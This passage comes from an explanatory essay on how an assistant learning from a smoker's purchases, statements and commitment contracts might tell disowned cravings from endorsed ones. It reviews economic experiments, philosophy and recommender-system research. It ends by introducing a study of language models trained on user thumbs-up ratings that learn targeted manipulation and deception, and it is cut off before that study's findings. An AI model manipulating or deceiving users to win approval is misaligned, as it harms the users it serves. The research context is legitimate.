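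The offer still seems to have helped. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave surprise tests with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers treated people they could not test. The higher estimate looks too large to come from the contract alone, because about half of those who signed would have had to quit because of it, and only a third passed even the first test. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have encouraged some people who turned it down. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the collectors who visited many clients for deposits. Take-up was 12 per cent with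 these visits and 4 per cent without them, so some smokers may have wanted the visits more than the penalty.

Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered a more expensive form of commitment. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited an office each evening and took a breathalyser test. Some could choose between a fixed payment and a sobriety-based one, which paid 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they did not. A driver who preferred the sobriety-based payment to a fixed 90 rupees may simply have expected to be sober more than half the time. He could never earn more by choosing it over a fixed 120 rupees, yet about half the drivers did. About a third chose it over a fixed 150 rupees, giving up at least 30 rupees a visit, or a tenth of a day's earnings.

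That is unusually strong demand. In another experiment that Schilbach cites, 59 per cent of students accepted a commitment when it was free and 9 per cent when it cost 25 cents. The Chennai drivers may have learned from years of drinking not to rely on good intentions. The sobriety payments raised the share who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but the drivers drank almost as much as before and mostly started later. Their choices are therefore good evidence that they wanted to be sober during the day, but weaker evidence that they wanted to drink less, although many of them told the researchers so.

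*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested phone time limits as a commitment device. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. A random group could also set daily limits that blocked an app once their time ran out, and they usually could not override the block immediately. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the experiment ended. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

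*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper on the same experiment, attributes 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than the limits removed because the paper's model includes habit. Using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, so a lasting cure for self-control problems would reduce use further over time. Another part of the experiment supports this, as people paid to cut down for three weeks were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group six weeks after the payments stopped.

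People varied widely around this average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An assistant that treated 31 per cent of everyone's screen time as unwanted would be badly wrong about both groups.

### Why someone might refuse

Most smokers turned CARES down, although nearly three-quarters of those in the study said they wanted to stop someday. Some probably had no serious wish to quit yet. Others may have naively expected to quit without help. A smoker who understands herself well can also have a good reason to refuse, because she may lose her deposit.

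Suppose Mara could sign a contract to forfeit 3 units of money if she smoked tomorrow. On an ordinary evening, the penalty would stop her, since 10 − 3 − 8.4 = −1.4, and she would be 2 units better off. On a dreadful evening, when a cigarette would give her 13 units of pleasure, she would smoke anyway and lose the 3 units. The contract is worth signing only if fewer than two in five evenings are dreadful.

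Now suppose her β is 0.5, so she counts the harm as only 6. She would smoke even on an ordinary evening, since 10 − 3 − 6 = 1, and would lose her money under the contract. If she knows this, she will refuse to sign, even though her problem is worse than before. If she believes her β is 0.7, she may sign and lose the money. Something similar may have happened in the savings experiment *When Commitment Fails*, where people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and penalties for falling behind. Of those who opened an account, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to make them keep to the plan. So if Mara refuses a contract, the assistant learns very little about whether she endorses her craving.

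### Why someone might accept

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) found that people's acceptance of commitment devices can mislead too. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 on condition that they made at least a certain number of visits in four weeks. The conditional payment attracted 64 per cent of members when the target was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that members made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, which casts doubt on economists' usual conclusion that people who accept such offers know they have a self-control problem.

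Nobody has a use for both contracts. Some members probably misjudged what the offers were worth, and others may have felt they ought to say yes. The researchers also told some members that people at the gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them more realistic about their own attendance, but their demand for the contracts to go more fell by 8 percentage points.

Even random mistakes can make commitment look much more popular than it is. In an example from the same paper, 5 per cent of people want a contract, but everyone picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time. About 14 per cent then sign up, and only about a third of them want the contract.

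This criticism applies less to the other experiments. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, and that those who did so also tended to show other signs of a self-control problem. Schilbach's drivers chose three times, and their demand for commitment did not fall as they learned what their choices cost them. Schilbach admits that some may still have wanted to please the researchers, but a third of the drivers gave up a tenth of a day's earnings for the commitment. The assistant should probably give more weight to a commitment that Mara pays for and renews than to one she accepts once because she was offered it on a screen.

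Carrera and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't depend on a yes-or-no choice. Suppose Mara expects not to smoke on 8 of the next 28 days, and a small reward would barely change this. A promise of $1 for each smoke-free day is then worth about $8 to her as income. If she would pay $12 for it, the other $4 suggests that she also values the incentive to abstain. By this method, gym members valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. The method works for large groups because individual errors tend to cancel out, but they don't for one person. About a third of the individual measurements were negative, as if those members wanted to exercise less. The method is therefore more useful for setting a tax than for finding out what Mara wants.

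People may also commit for reasons that have little to do with temptation. *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a laboratory study of tasks that required effort or waiting, found that people's commitments looked more like attempts to raise their own motivation than precautions against failures of willpower.

### Lapse or change of mind

At nine on Friday evening, Mara tells the assistant to lift the block she asked for on Monday. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that she was too strict with herself. Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the usual pattern of temptation with someone who plans to watch one episode of a TV series during a coffee break. After the first episode she would rather watch a second, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one. Thoma suggests that this return to the earlier preference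 may be a sign that she never lost her original goal and was only briefly confused about what she wanted. If Mara asks for the block again on Saturday morning, her Friday request looks like a lapse.

But the brief preference is sometimes the better guide. Thoma borrows an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her request may reflect her values more accurately than her earlier decision did. So the timing of Mara's preferences isn't enough to decide between them. It also matters whether she has learned something since Monday, such as how bad withdrawal would be.

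### Does Monday's choice bind Friday?

Suppose that on Friday Mara really does prefer to smoke. If rationality means serving one's present preferences well, it is hard to see why her Monday preference should count against her Friday one. Thoma considers two attempts to explain why it should.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people should judge their policies for making decisions, not each decision separately. A policy of keeping resolutions may serve Mara better than a policy of yielding to every craving. Thoma replies that, by Mara's preferences on Friday, the best policy is to keep all her resolutions except this one.

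Another philosopher, Edward McClennen, compared resisting temptation to cooperation between the successive stages of a person's life, which all gain if each does its part. Thoma doubts this comparison. If the stages are like separate people, Friday's Mara never agreed to cooperate. If they are one person, Mara has changed her mind, and her new preference replaces the old one.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie also treats willpower as a kind of bargaining between successive selves, but in his account Friday's Mara has a reason of her own to hold out. She treats tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later evenings. Suppose she believes that whatever she does tonight, she will also do on the next two evenings. With a β of 0.7, she counts the pleasure of the three cigarettes as 10 + 7 + 7 = 24 and the harm as 3 × 8.4 = 25.2, so she abstains. If she had considered only tonight's cigarette,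 she would have smoked it, because its pleasure (10) outweighs its discounted harm (8.4).

This bargain depends on her not believing that tonight is an exception. Thoma is right that she would prefer a policy with just one exception, but on Ainslie's account she may not be able to trust herself to stop at one. The same mechanism can make a single lapse disastrous, because the lapse destroys her confidence that she will abstain later. If Mara smokes heavily all weekend after one cigarette on Friday, she may have lost faith in her resolution but still want what it was for. Personal rules can also become too rigid, so that she refuses a cigarette she would enjoy with her old friend only because smoking it would count as a failure. A commitment she has kept for a long time is therefore not always reliable evidence of what she wants.

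Thoma's preferred solution is to allow that preferences can misrepresent a person's deeper concerns. If Mara cared as much on Friday as on Monday about not being moved by the craving, then refusing the cigarette serves what she wants on Friday too. On this view, Monday's instruction matters because it is evidence of a concern that may have lasted, not because it came first. The assistant has to judge whether the concern did last.

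Mara asked for the block because she expected to argue against it on Friday, so a block that lifts whenever she asks is useless to her. The phone limits avoided this problem by delaying any change until the next day. A participant who had changed her mind could still adjust her limit, but not in time to act on a craving that would pass by morning.

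## How should a reward model use what people say about their cravings?

A deposit contract doesn't show why Mara wants to avoid smoking, so the assistant has to rely on testimony, meaning what she says about her desires in surveys, conversation or instructions. But unlike a deposit, testimony puts none of her money at risk.

Smokers often say they want to quit. Most of those in the Philippine deposit study did, though few signed a deposit contract. Because most smokers say this, it can't do much to distinguish those who disown their cravings from those who don't. The usual survey question is also about quitting, and a man who endorses his craving may still want to quit to protect his lungs.

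### Is it only polite talk?

The economist Bryan Caplan would give very little weight to what people say about their cravings. In *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006), he separates what people can't do from what they don't want to do. A paralysed man can't walk, whatever anyone offers him. Heavy drinkers, in his view, could stop but care more about alcohol than about their jobs or families. Few admit this, because families and courts are more lenient with people who express regret and a wish to change.

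Under Caplan's test, a drinker who would stop at gunpoint was able to stop all along. Much milder incentives often work too. Drug users buy less when prices rise, and many heavy users abstain when a treatment programme pays them to.

In a 2018 Econlib post, Caplan compares "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", which usually means that the speaker would rather do something else. Everyone understands the party excuse, and it would be rude to be more exact, so he doesn't think most drinkers who say they can't stop are lying.

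The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued with Caplan about this since 2015. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, Alexander describes a man who stops drinking and goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. After a very bad day he binges, is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and then goes back to his meetings. These are extraordinary lengths to go to if he only wanted an excuse for drinking. Caplan replies in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that people often feel torn and remorseful without being ill, and gives the example of Judas's remorse after betraying Jesus.

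Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answers the gun test with the example of shingles, an infection that can itch terribly. When he had it, he scratched constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint. By Caplan's test, the infection merely gave him a preference for scratching. Alexander would rather call that preference an urge, meaning a preference that a person would prefer not to have, and keep the word "goal" for preferences the person endorses.

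He illustrates the difference with a drinker whose urge to drink has a strength of 200 and whose wish to look after his family has a strength of 100. A drug cuts the urge to 180. Support from Alcoholics Anonymous, therapy, a threat from his boss, a $20,000 deposit and a book on self-control raise the pull of sobriety to 190, so he stays sober. Then a friend dies and he stops going to meetings. The urge returns to 200, the pull of sobriety falls to 170, and he relapses. The drinker responds to incentives throughout, but he never endorses the urge.

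Caplan's evidence about incentives therefore doesn't bear on whether people disown their cravings, since Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts might both put down the drug at gunpoint. In another Econlib post, Caplan concedes that many alcoholics would press a button to eliminate their craving if they could, but he calls this a preference about preferences and denies that it makes them ill. A value learner doesn't have to settle whether they are ill, because it only has to learn what people think of their cravings.

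The point about politeness is harder to dismiss. If Mara expects the assistant to approve when she says she wants to quit, her saying so is weaker evidence that she does. She may be more candid if nothing depends on her answer and nobody else will see it, as the people Kennett and colleagues interviewed seem to have been.

The wording of the question also matters, because a drinker might press Caplan's button only to save his liver or his marriage. The assistant could instead ask Mara whether she would still mind acting on her craving if cigarettes were harmless and free. A smoker worried only about her lungs should say no. If Mara says yes, she has probably understood the question as one about the craving.

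Caplan also argues that if inner conflict were as important as Alexander thinks, stickK, a website where people make commitment contracts, would be a giant company, but it is tiny. However, smokers also refuse these contracts for other reasons, so low demand is only weak evidence that people are content with their cravings.

### Asking before or after a dose

Even a sincere answer can depend on when the assistant asks. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) reports an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The researchers offered them real choices between money and an extra dose of buprenorphine in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Participants who had just taken a dose valued the extra one at a median of $35. Those who were waiting for a dose,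 and craving it, valued the extra one at $60, or $75 if they could have it immediately.

The participants could expect to be in the same state five days later no matter when they answered, so the difference between $35 and $60 came from how they felt when answering. The researchers concluded that addicts underestimate the effect of deprivation when they are not deprived. The study had only 13 participants, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the pattern matches what psychologists have found for hunger and thirst.

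In the earlier example, Mara's craving has a strength of 5 and her pull to quit a strength of 3. If she underestimated the craving in the same proportion just after a cigarette, she would report it as about 2.9. The assistant would conclude that her pull to quit was already stronger and that she didn't need nicotine patches. It should therefore ask her to rate the craving while she is having it.

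The experiment didn't test whether Mara endorses the craving, which is a different question. When she is calm, she has time to consider her answer, but she may forget what the cigarette does for her. She remembers that very well during a craving, but then she also has a motive to defend smoking. It is safest to ask her at both times. If she rejects the craving even while holding an unlit cigarette, her answer is more convincing because it goes against what she wants at that moment. The assistant should be less sure if she rejects it only after smoking.

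### Describing a preference or showing it

Adding Mara's statements to a reward model's training data might not help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that records of what people prefer mix their values with addictions, social pressure and passing fads without marking which is which, and that plain-text descriptions of values have the same fault. If a developer treats "I hate needing these" as one more preference to set against Mara's purchases, the reward model will not capture that the sentence is about one of the desires behind those purchases.

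Recent experiments have compared what people tell an AI with what they choose or reward. None involved cravings, and what they imply for Mara depends on how the researchers measured success.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later chose between 13 new pairs themselves. An AI that saw only their earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, compared with 71 per cent for an AI that saw only their instructions and 65 per cent for an AI with no information about the person. Two well-selected earlier choices were enough for the AI to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

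The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When an AI wrote the instructions from a person's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73 per cent. People were also poor at judging which AI predicted them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the right one, which is not clearly better than chance.

Measuring success by how well the AI predicts a person's later choices makes sense for lotteries, but for Mara it would reward an assistant for predicting that she will smoke. Her instruction to leave cigarettes out would count as a bad description of her preferences because she fails to follow it. Ellis and Huang recognise the problem and leave cases of present bias, and of people saying what sounds good, to future research, because the person's true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

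Another of their results matters more for a disowned craving. They gave AI models both the choices and the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent. If a developer doesn't decide what the assistant should do when Mara's words and purchases conflict, its behaviour may depend on which company's model it runs on.

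General statements can also be much less informative than specific ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who rated how much they cared about seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Chen and colleagues measured each quality in the text itself, for example by counting words of caution as a sign of safety. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality did not clearly give higher scores to answers with more of it by these measures. They did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, so their stated priorities were still somewhat informative.

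The survey had no question about length, but length had the strongest association with the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer (a typical amount of variation) scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. Some participants had asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, and these requests predicted how much they rewarded length, even when the requests came from earlier conversations. But a person whose comments favoured short answers by one standard deviation more than average gave only about 0.8 points less for the same extra length. Many people who asked for brevity may therefore have kept scoring long answers higher.

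This looks a little like Mara's situation, though the study can't show whether these people disowned their taste for long answers or just found some long answers worth reading. The study does suggest that "don't show me tobacco shops after eight" would be more useful to an assistant than "my health matters to me". The assistant would still have to ask why Mara wanted the restriction.

Conversation could help with that. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people work out what they think. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near other workers' orchards and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. A language model proposed features each person might be relying on and suggested others, which the person accepted or rejected. The model then classified new scenes using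 the whole conversation. Its answers matched the person's own 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue (both figures adjust for one answer being more common). In a second study, nine people considered dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

Here the measure of success is closer to what a value learner needs, because participants judged how an agent ought to behave and were not tempted themselves. A similar dialogue might establish whether Mara objects to the damage to her lungs, to the craving, or to both. But some participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. They judged the new scenes after the conversation, so part of the improvement may have come from the system influencing the judgements it then had to predict.

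An assistant could influence Mara in the same way. If it asks whether the craving feels like an intruder, she may start to describe it as one. Kanwal and Tran regard every attempt to measure preferences as an intervention, since people's answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. The assistant should at least ask Mara both what she would miss about smoking and what she dislikes about it. It could also repeat the question a week later without the suggestions, to see whether her answer lasts.

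### Combining words, smoking and a contract

Suppose the assistant knows that Mara smokes, says she wants to quit, and has either signed or refused a deposit contract. It can use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence. It starts with the odds that she disowns her craving, then multiplies them by how many times more likely each piece of evidence is if she disowns the craving than if she doesn't. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so the figures that follow are illustrative.

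Suppose the odds that Mara disowns her craving start at 1 to 1. Assuming that people who disown their craving and people who don't are equally likely to smoke, her smoking doesn't change these odds. Suppose also that 90 per cent of smokers who disown their craving say they want to quit, and 50 per cent of other smokers do. Mara's statement that she wants to quit is then 1.8 times as likely if she disowns the craving, so the odds rise to 1.8 to 1, a probability of about 64 per cent.

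Now suppose that 10 per cent of smokers who disown their craving would sign the contract, and 2 per cent of other smokers would. If Mara signs, the odds rise to 1.8 × 5 = 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If she refuses, they fall to 1.8 × 0.90/0.98, which is about 1.65 to 1, or 62 per cent. Her refusal changes the odds little because almost everyone in both groups refuses.

Whether the assistant should down-weight the craving also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly down-weighting a craving she doesn't disown costs her 3 units, and wrongly giving full weight to one she does disown costs her 2. If p is the probability that she disowns it, down-weighting has the lower expected cost when

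3(1 − p) < 2p

which means that p must be above 60 per cent. If Mara signed the contract, the decision is easy, because down-weighting has an expected cost of 0.3 and full weight has an expected cost of 1.8. If she refused, the costs are about 1.13 and 1.25, which is nearly a tie. A small change in the assumptions would reverse the decision. If wrongly down-weighting cost 4 units instead of 3, for example, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

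Because the expected losses are so close, asking Mara another question may be worthwhile. Suppose the assistant asks whether she would still mind acting on the craving if cigarettes were harmless and free. Suppose also that 70 per cent of people who disown their craving would say yes, compared with 30 per cent of the others. If she refused the contract, a yes raises the probability that she disowns the craving from 62 to 79 per cent and a no lowers it to 41 per cent, so the assistant's choice depends on her answer. Asking reduces the expected loss from 1.13 to 0.71, so it is worthwhile if the question bothers her by less than about 0.42 units.

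If she signed the contract, the same question is useless, because even a no would leave the probability at 79 per cent and the assistant would still down-weight the craving.

### When the evidence overlaps

These calculations treat each piece of evidence as independent, which is probably wrong. People who sign a contract to stop smoking nearly always say they want to quit. If all of them do, Mara's statement adds no evidence once she has signed. The odds are then 5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the probability is 83 per cent. The table compares the two assumptions.

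| What the assistant knows | Probability she disowns the craving, if the evidence is independent | Probability, if everyone who signs also says she wants to quit |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 50% | 50% |
| She smokes and says she wants to quit | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| She also signs the contract | 90% | 83.3% |
| She refuses the contract instead | 62.3% | 62.5% |

The evidence could be weaker still if some smokers sign to please the bank worker. Suppose a friendly worker raises the signing rate from 2 to 5 per cent among smokers who don't disown their craving, while the rate among those who do stays at 10 per cent. Mara is then only twice as likely to sign if she disowns the craving as if she doesn't. If everyone who signs also says she wants to quit, the probability that Mara disowns her craving is 67 per cent, not far above the threshold.

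Repeated statements can mislead an assistant in the same way. If Mara says on three evenings that she wants to quit, and the assistant treats each statement as new evidence, the odds rise to 1.8³, or about 5.8 to 1, a probability of 85 per cent. But if she says it each time because she thinks the assistant wants to hear it, the probability should stay at 64 per cent. A second question is therefore most useful when it differs from the first, or when Mara answers it in a different mood or with less reason to please the assistant.

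Better evidence can make the assistant more confident that Mara disowns her craving but, as with the preacher Pierpont, it can't show that she is right to disown it.

### Down-weighting a craving or refusing an order

Down-weighting Mara's craving changes the assistant's estimate of what she wants, which affects what it does when she lets it choose. It might leave cigarettes off the weekly order or show her nicotine patches first. If she then asks for cigarettes, the assistant can still buy them. Refusing would override her choice, which is a much more serious step than down-weighting.

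The calculation can represent this difference as a difference in harm. If Mara can put cigarettes back on the order with one tap, wrongly leaving them off might do her only 1 unit of harm. If the opposite mistake still does 2 units, the threshold is 33 per cent, and the assistant could leave them off based on her testimony alone. But wrongly refusing a direct order would deny her something she endorses and take the decision away from her. If that did 30 units of harm, the threshold would be 30/32, or about 94 per cent, which even her testimony and a signed contract together would not reach.

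The case is different if Mara requested the block herself, because the assistant would be carrying out one of her instructions against another. Alexander similarly defends psychiatric treatment as support for goals that people have set for themselves. On that view, if Mara tells the assistant on Monday morning that she hates being moved by the craving, it could offer to set up a block, but it would need her agreement before refusing her order on Friday night.

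## What have systems that learn from clicks and ratings done with temptation?

Companies that run online feeds already face Mara's problem on a large scale. A recommender system, the program that picks which videos or posts to show, usually learns from what people click, watch and like, so it can easily treat what tempts people as what they want. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for nearly a third of people's use of such apps, so the error could be large.

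### One user, two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she visits at all, knowing that system 1 may keep her there longer than she would like.

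Let v be the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested, and q the chance after each item that its interest continues. Let p be the chance that an item triggers system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Finally, let W be the value of whatever else she could do with the time an item takes. If she visits, her expected utility is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

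and the expected number of items she sees is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The second covers the items she watches after system 2 has had enough, and she loses W on each one.

Suppose Mara watches short videos, with v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.8. System 2 wants five videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 2.5 in total. If p is 0.5, she watches one more on impulse, for a total of 6, and her utility is 1.5. If p rises to 0.7, she watches about 7.3 and her utility falls to about 0.2. If p is 0.8, a visit would leave her 1.5 units worse off, so she stays away. If a company kept making its videos more moreish, it would see her sessions lengthen to 7.5 videos, where her utility reaches zero, and then see her quit abruptly.

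The company can't tell from session length alone that something is wrong. If p stayed at 0.5 and better videos held system 2's interest for 6.3 items instead of five, her sessions would also last 7.3 items, but her utility would be about 2.2. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would make the same mistake if it judged their welfare by how long they stayed.

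Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose the more moreish videos are also better, so that v is 1.5 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases Mara's utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Beyond that point her utility falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86 and she is watching nearly 11 videos a visit.

Some evidence is consistent with visits that start well and go on too long. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reviews research in which people rarely regretted messaging or posting but often regretted scrolling through a feed. In an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots, people felt the most regret when they strayed from what they had picked up the phone to do, which happened in about 60 per cent of sessions.

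In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, so an item's appeal to system 1 adds nothing to her utility. Heathwood would presumably count that appeal if it was genuine. System 2 objects only to the lost time, so a user can overstay in this model without disowning any desire. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness lacks an important feature of addiction, because watching videos today doesn't change how much she will want or enjoy tomorrow's.

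### Looking for value in return visits

If the length of a visit is ambiguous, the decision to come back might be more informative. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that both moreish and valuable content make a user more likely to return, but that the effect of moreish content fades sooner. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. A visit that ended t days ago adds

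α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the current rate of visits. The first term represents impulse and the second reflective value. Each α is the number of later visits that one visit triggers in total, and each β is how quickly that effect fades.

In most of their simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If a visit had equal total effects through impulse and value, the impulse effect would be four times as strong as the value effect immediately afterwards, but two days later the value effect would be about 100 times as strong. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough visits and varied enough content, a platform could estimate the two effects separately and then recommend content that has the lasting one. The proof assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. They tested the method only on data simulated from their model.

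The statistics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but the developer has to assume that the slow one reflects what is valuable. That assumption may be reasonable for clickbait, which people tire of, but it would be badly wrong for cigarettes. Mara has gone back to the tobacco shop for years, and her lasting tendency to return could be a symptom of the addiction. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

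### Comparing choices with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as well as choices. Each item has an enrichment u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation v, its immediate pull. She chooses the item with the highest value of

λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)v

and rates an item after consuming it according to

λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)v

They assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

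Suppose λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75. A documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a cat video has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9. The cat video has the higher choice score, 7.25 to 3.5, but the documentary gets the better rating, 6.5 to 3.75. A system that knew both weights could calculate each item's enrichment from these scores. In practice, it has to estimate the weights too. If it wrongly assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone, it would put the cat video's enrichment at 3.75, nearly twice the true figure.

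Even when the system has its estimates, recommending the most enriching item may be a poor strategy, because the user may not watch it. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The user can always do something else, and the best recommendation depends on that alternative. Suppose it is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0, a temptation of 8 and a choice score of 6. She would gamble rather than watch the documentary. But she would watch a popular science show with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 7, because it scores 6.5, and she would gain 5. Adding the cat video to the list would do harm, because she would choose it instead and gain only 2.

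When a student could be revising for an exam instead, Anwar and colleagues suggest recommending something dull enough to send the student back to work. For Mara, the equivalent of the science show might be a nicotine lozenge she likes, which could do her more good than a better treatment she doesn't use.

In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. It also did best in a test based on real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. But the site had no record of which films people had been offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated the offers. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The test therefore can't show that people's ratings are more reflective than their choices, an assumption the method depends on.

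### Can users steer the system themselves?

A user who knows how a feed works could refuse to open what tempts her, so that it learns to show her something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how often she would have to refuse. Again, system 2 decides whether she opens an item and system 1 decides how long she stays. If tempting videos hold her for ten minutes on average and worthwhile ones for five, an algorithm that maximises viewing time would do better to show her the worthwhile ones only if she opens fewer than half of the tempting ones. Each time she refuses, she loses whatever she would have got from the video.

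The effort is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that below a critical horizon the user does better to give in, and the algorithm in effect trains her. This suggests that the people who care least about the future, who are probably also the most prone to temptation, are the worst placed to correct their own feeds. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that gives the user nothing, shortens the critical horizon considerably. Such a click works a little like paying for a commitment device.

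Users could also tell the system what they want. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict how well each item fits a user's request, such as no political content after 8 p.m. The system multiplies this prediction by a weight and adds it to the usual score, which is based largely on engagement. Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd felt more in control and more satisfied with this system, and they engaged with its recommendations no less. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically set such weights by experiment, although users could set this one themselves. If a platform judged those experiments by engagement, it could give little weight to the requests that conflict with temptation.

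Requests to see less of something may also be harder to satisfy than requests to see more. This matters here because asking to avoid something is the closer of the two to disowning a craving. *Compass* (2026) tested a video feed that prompted people to reflect on it as they scrolled. Content they had asked to see more of made up 49 per cent of their feeds, compared with 20 per cent for a control group. But they did not see significantly less of what they had asked to avoid, and they did not rate their time as significantly better spent.

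The more recent *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sounds relevant but addresses a different problem. Its fast and slow systems are parts of the recommender, which uses more computation for users whose next choice is hard to predict. This improves the predictions, but predicting more accurately that Mara will click on a cigarette advert doesn't help in deciding whether to show it to her.

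### Recommending what people ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment. In it, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles and rated how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train one program to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. The program trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

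They then gave 6,488 new participants an article chosen by one of the programs or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two programs would have picked different articles. Of those offered the article they were predicted to actually want, 52 per cent chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent of those offered their predicted ideal. Everyone then read the article they had been offered. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the ideal article less (3.5 against 4.0) but felt it had made them better off (3.9 against 3.2) and their time had been better spent (4.3 against 3.9). Those given the ideal article were also willing to pay about 19 per cent more for the service.

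This is good evidence that clicks and people's own judgements of benefit can point in opposite directions. But each person read only one article, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would stay for months with a feed meant to improve them. "Ideally" is also looser than disowning, because someone can think she ought to read more about pensions without minding that she likes gossip.

### Training a chatbot on approval

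Chatbot developers can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer, which looks like a more considered signal than a click. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns to maximise these ratings. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and was then trained to give more answers like its best-rated ones and fewer like its worst-rated ones.

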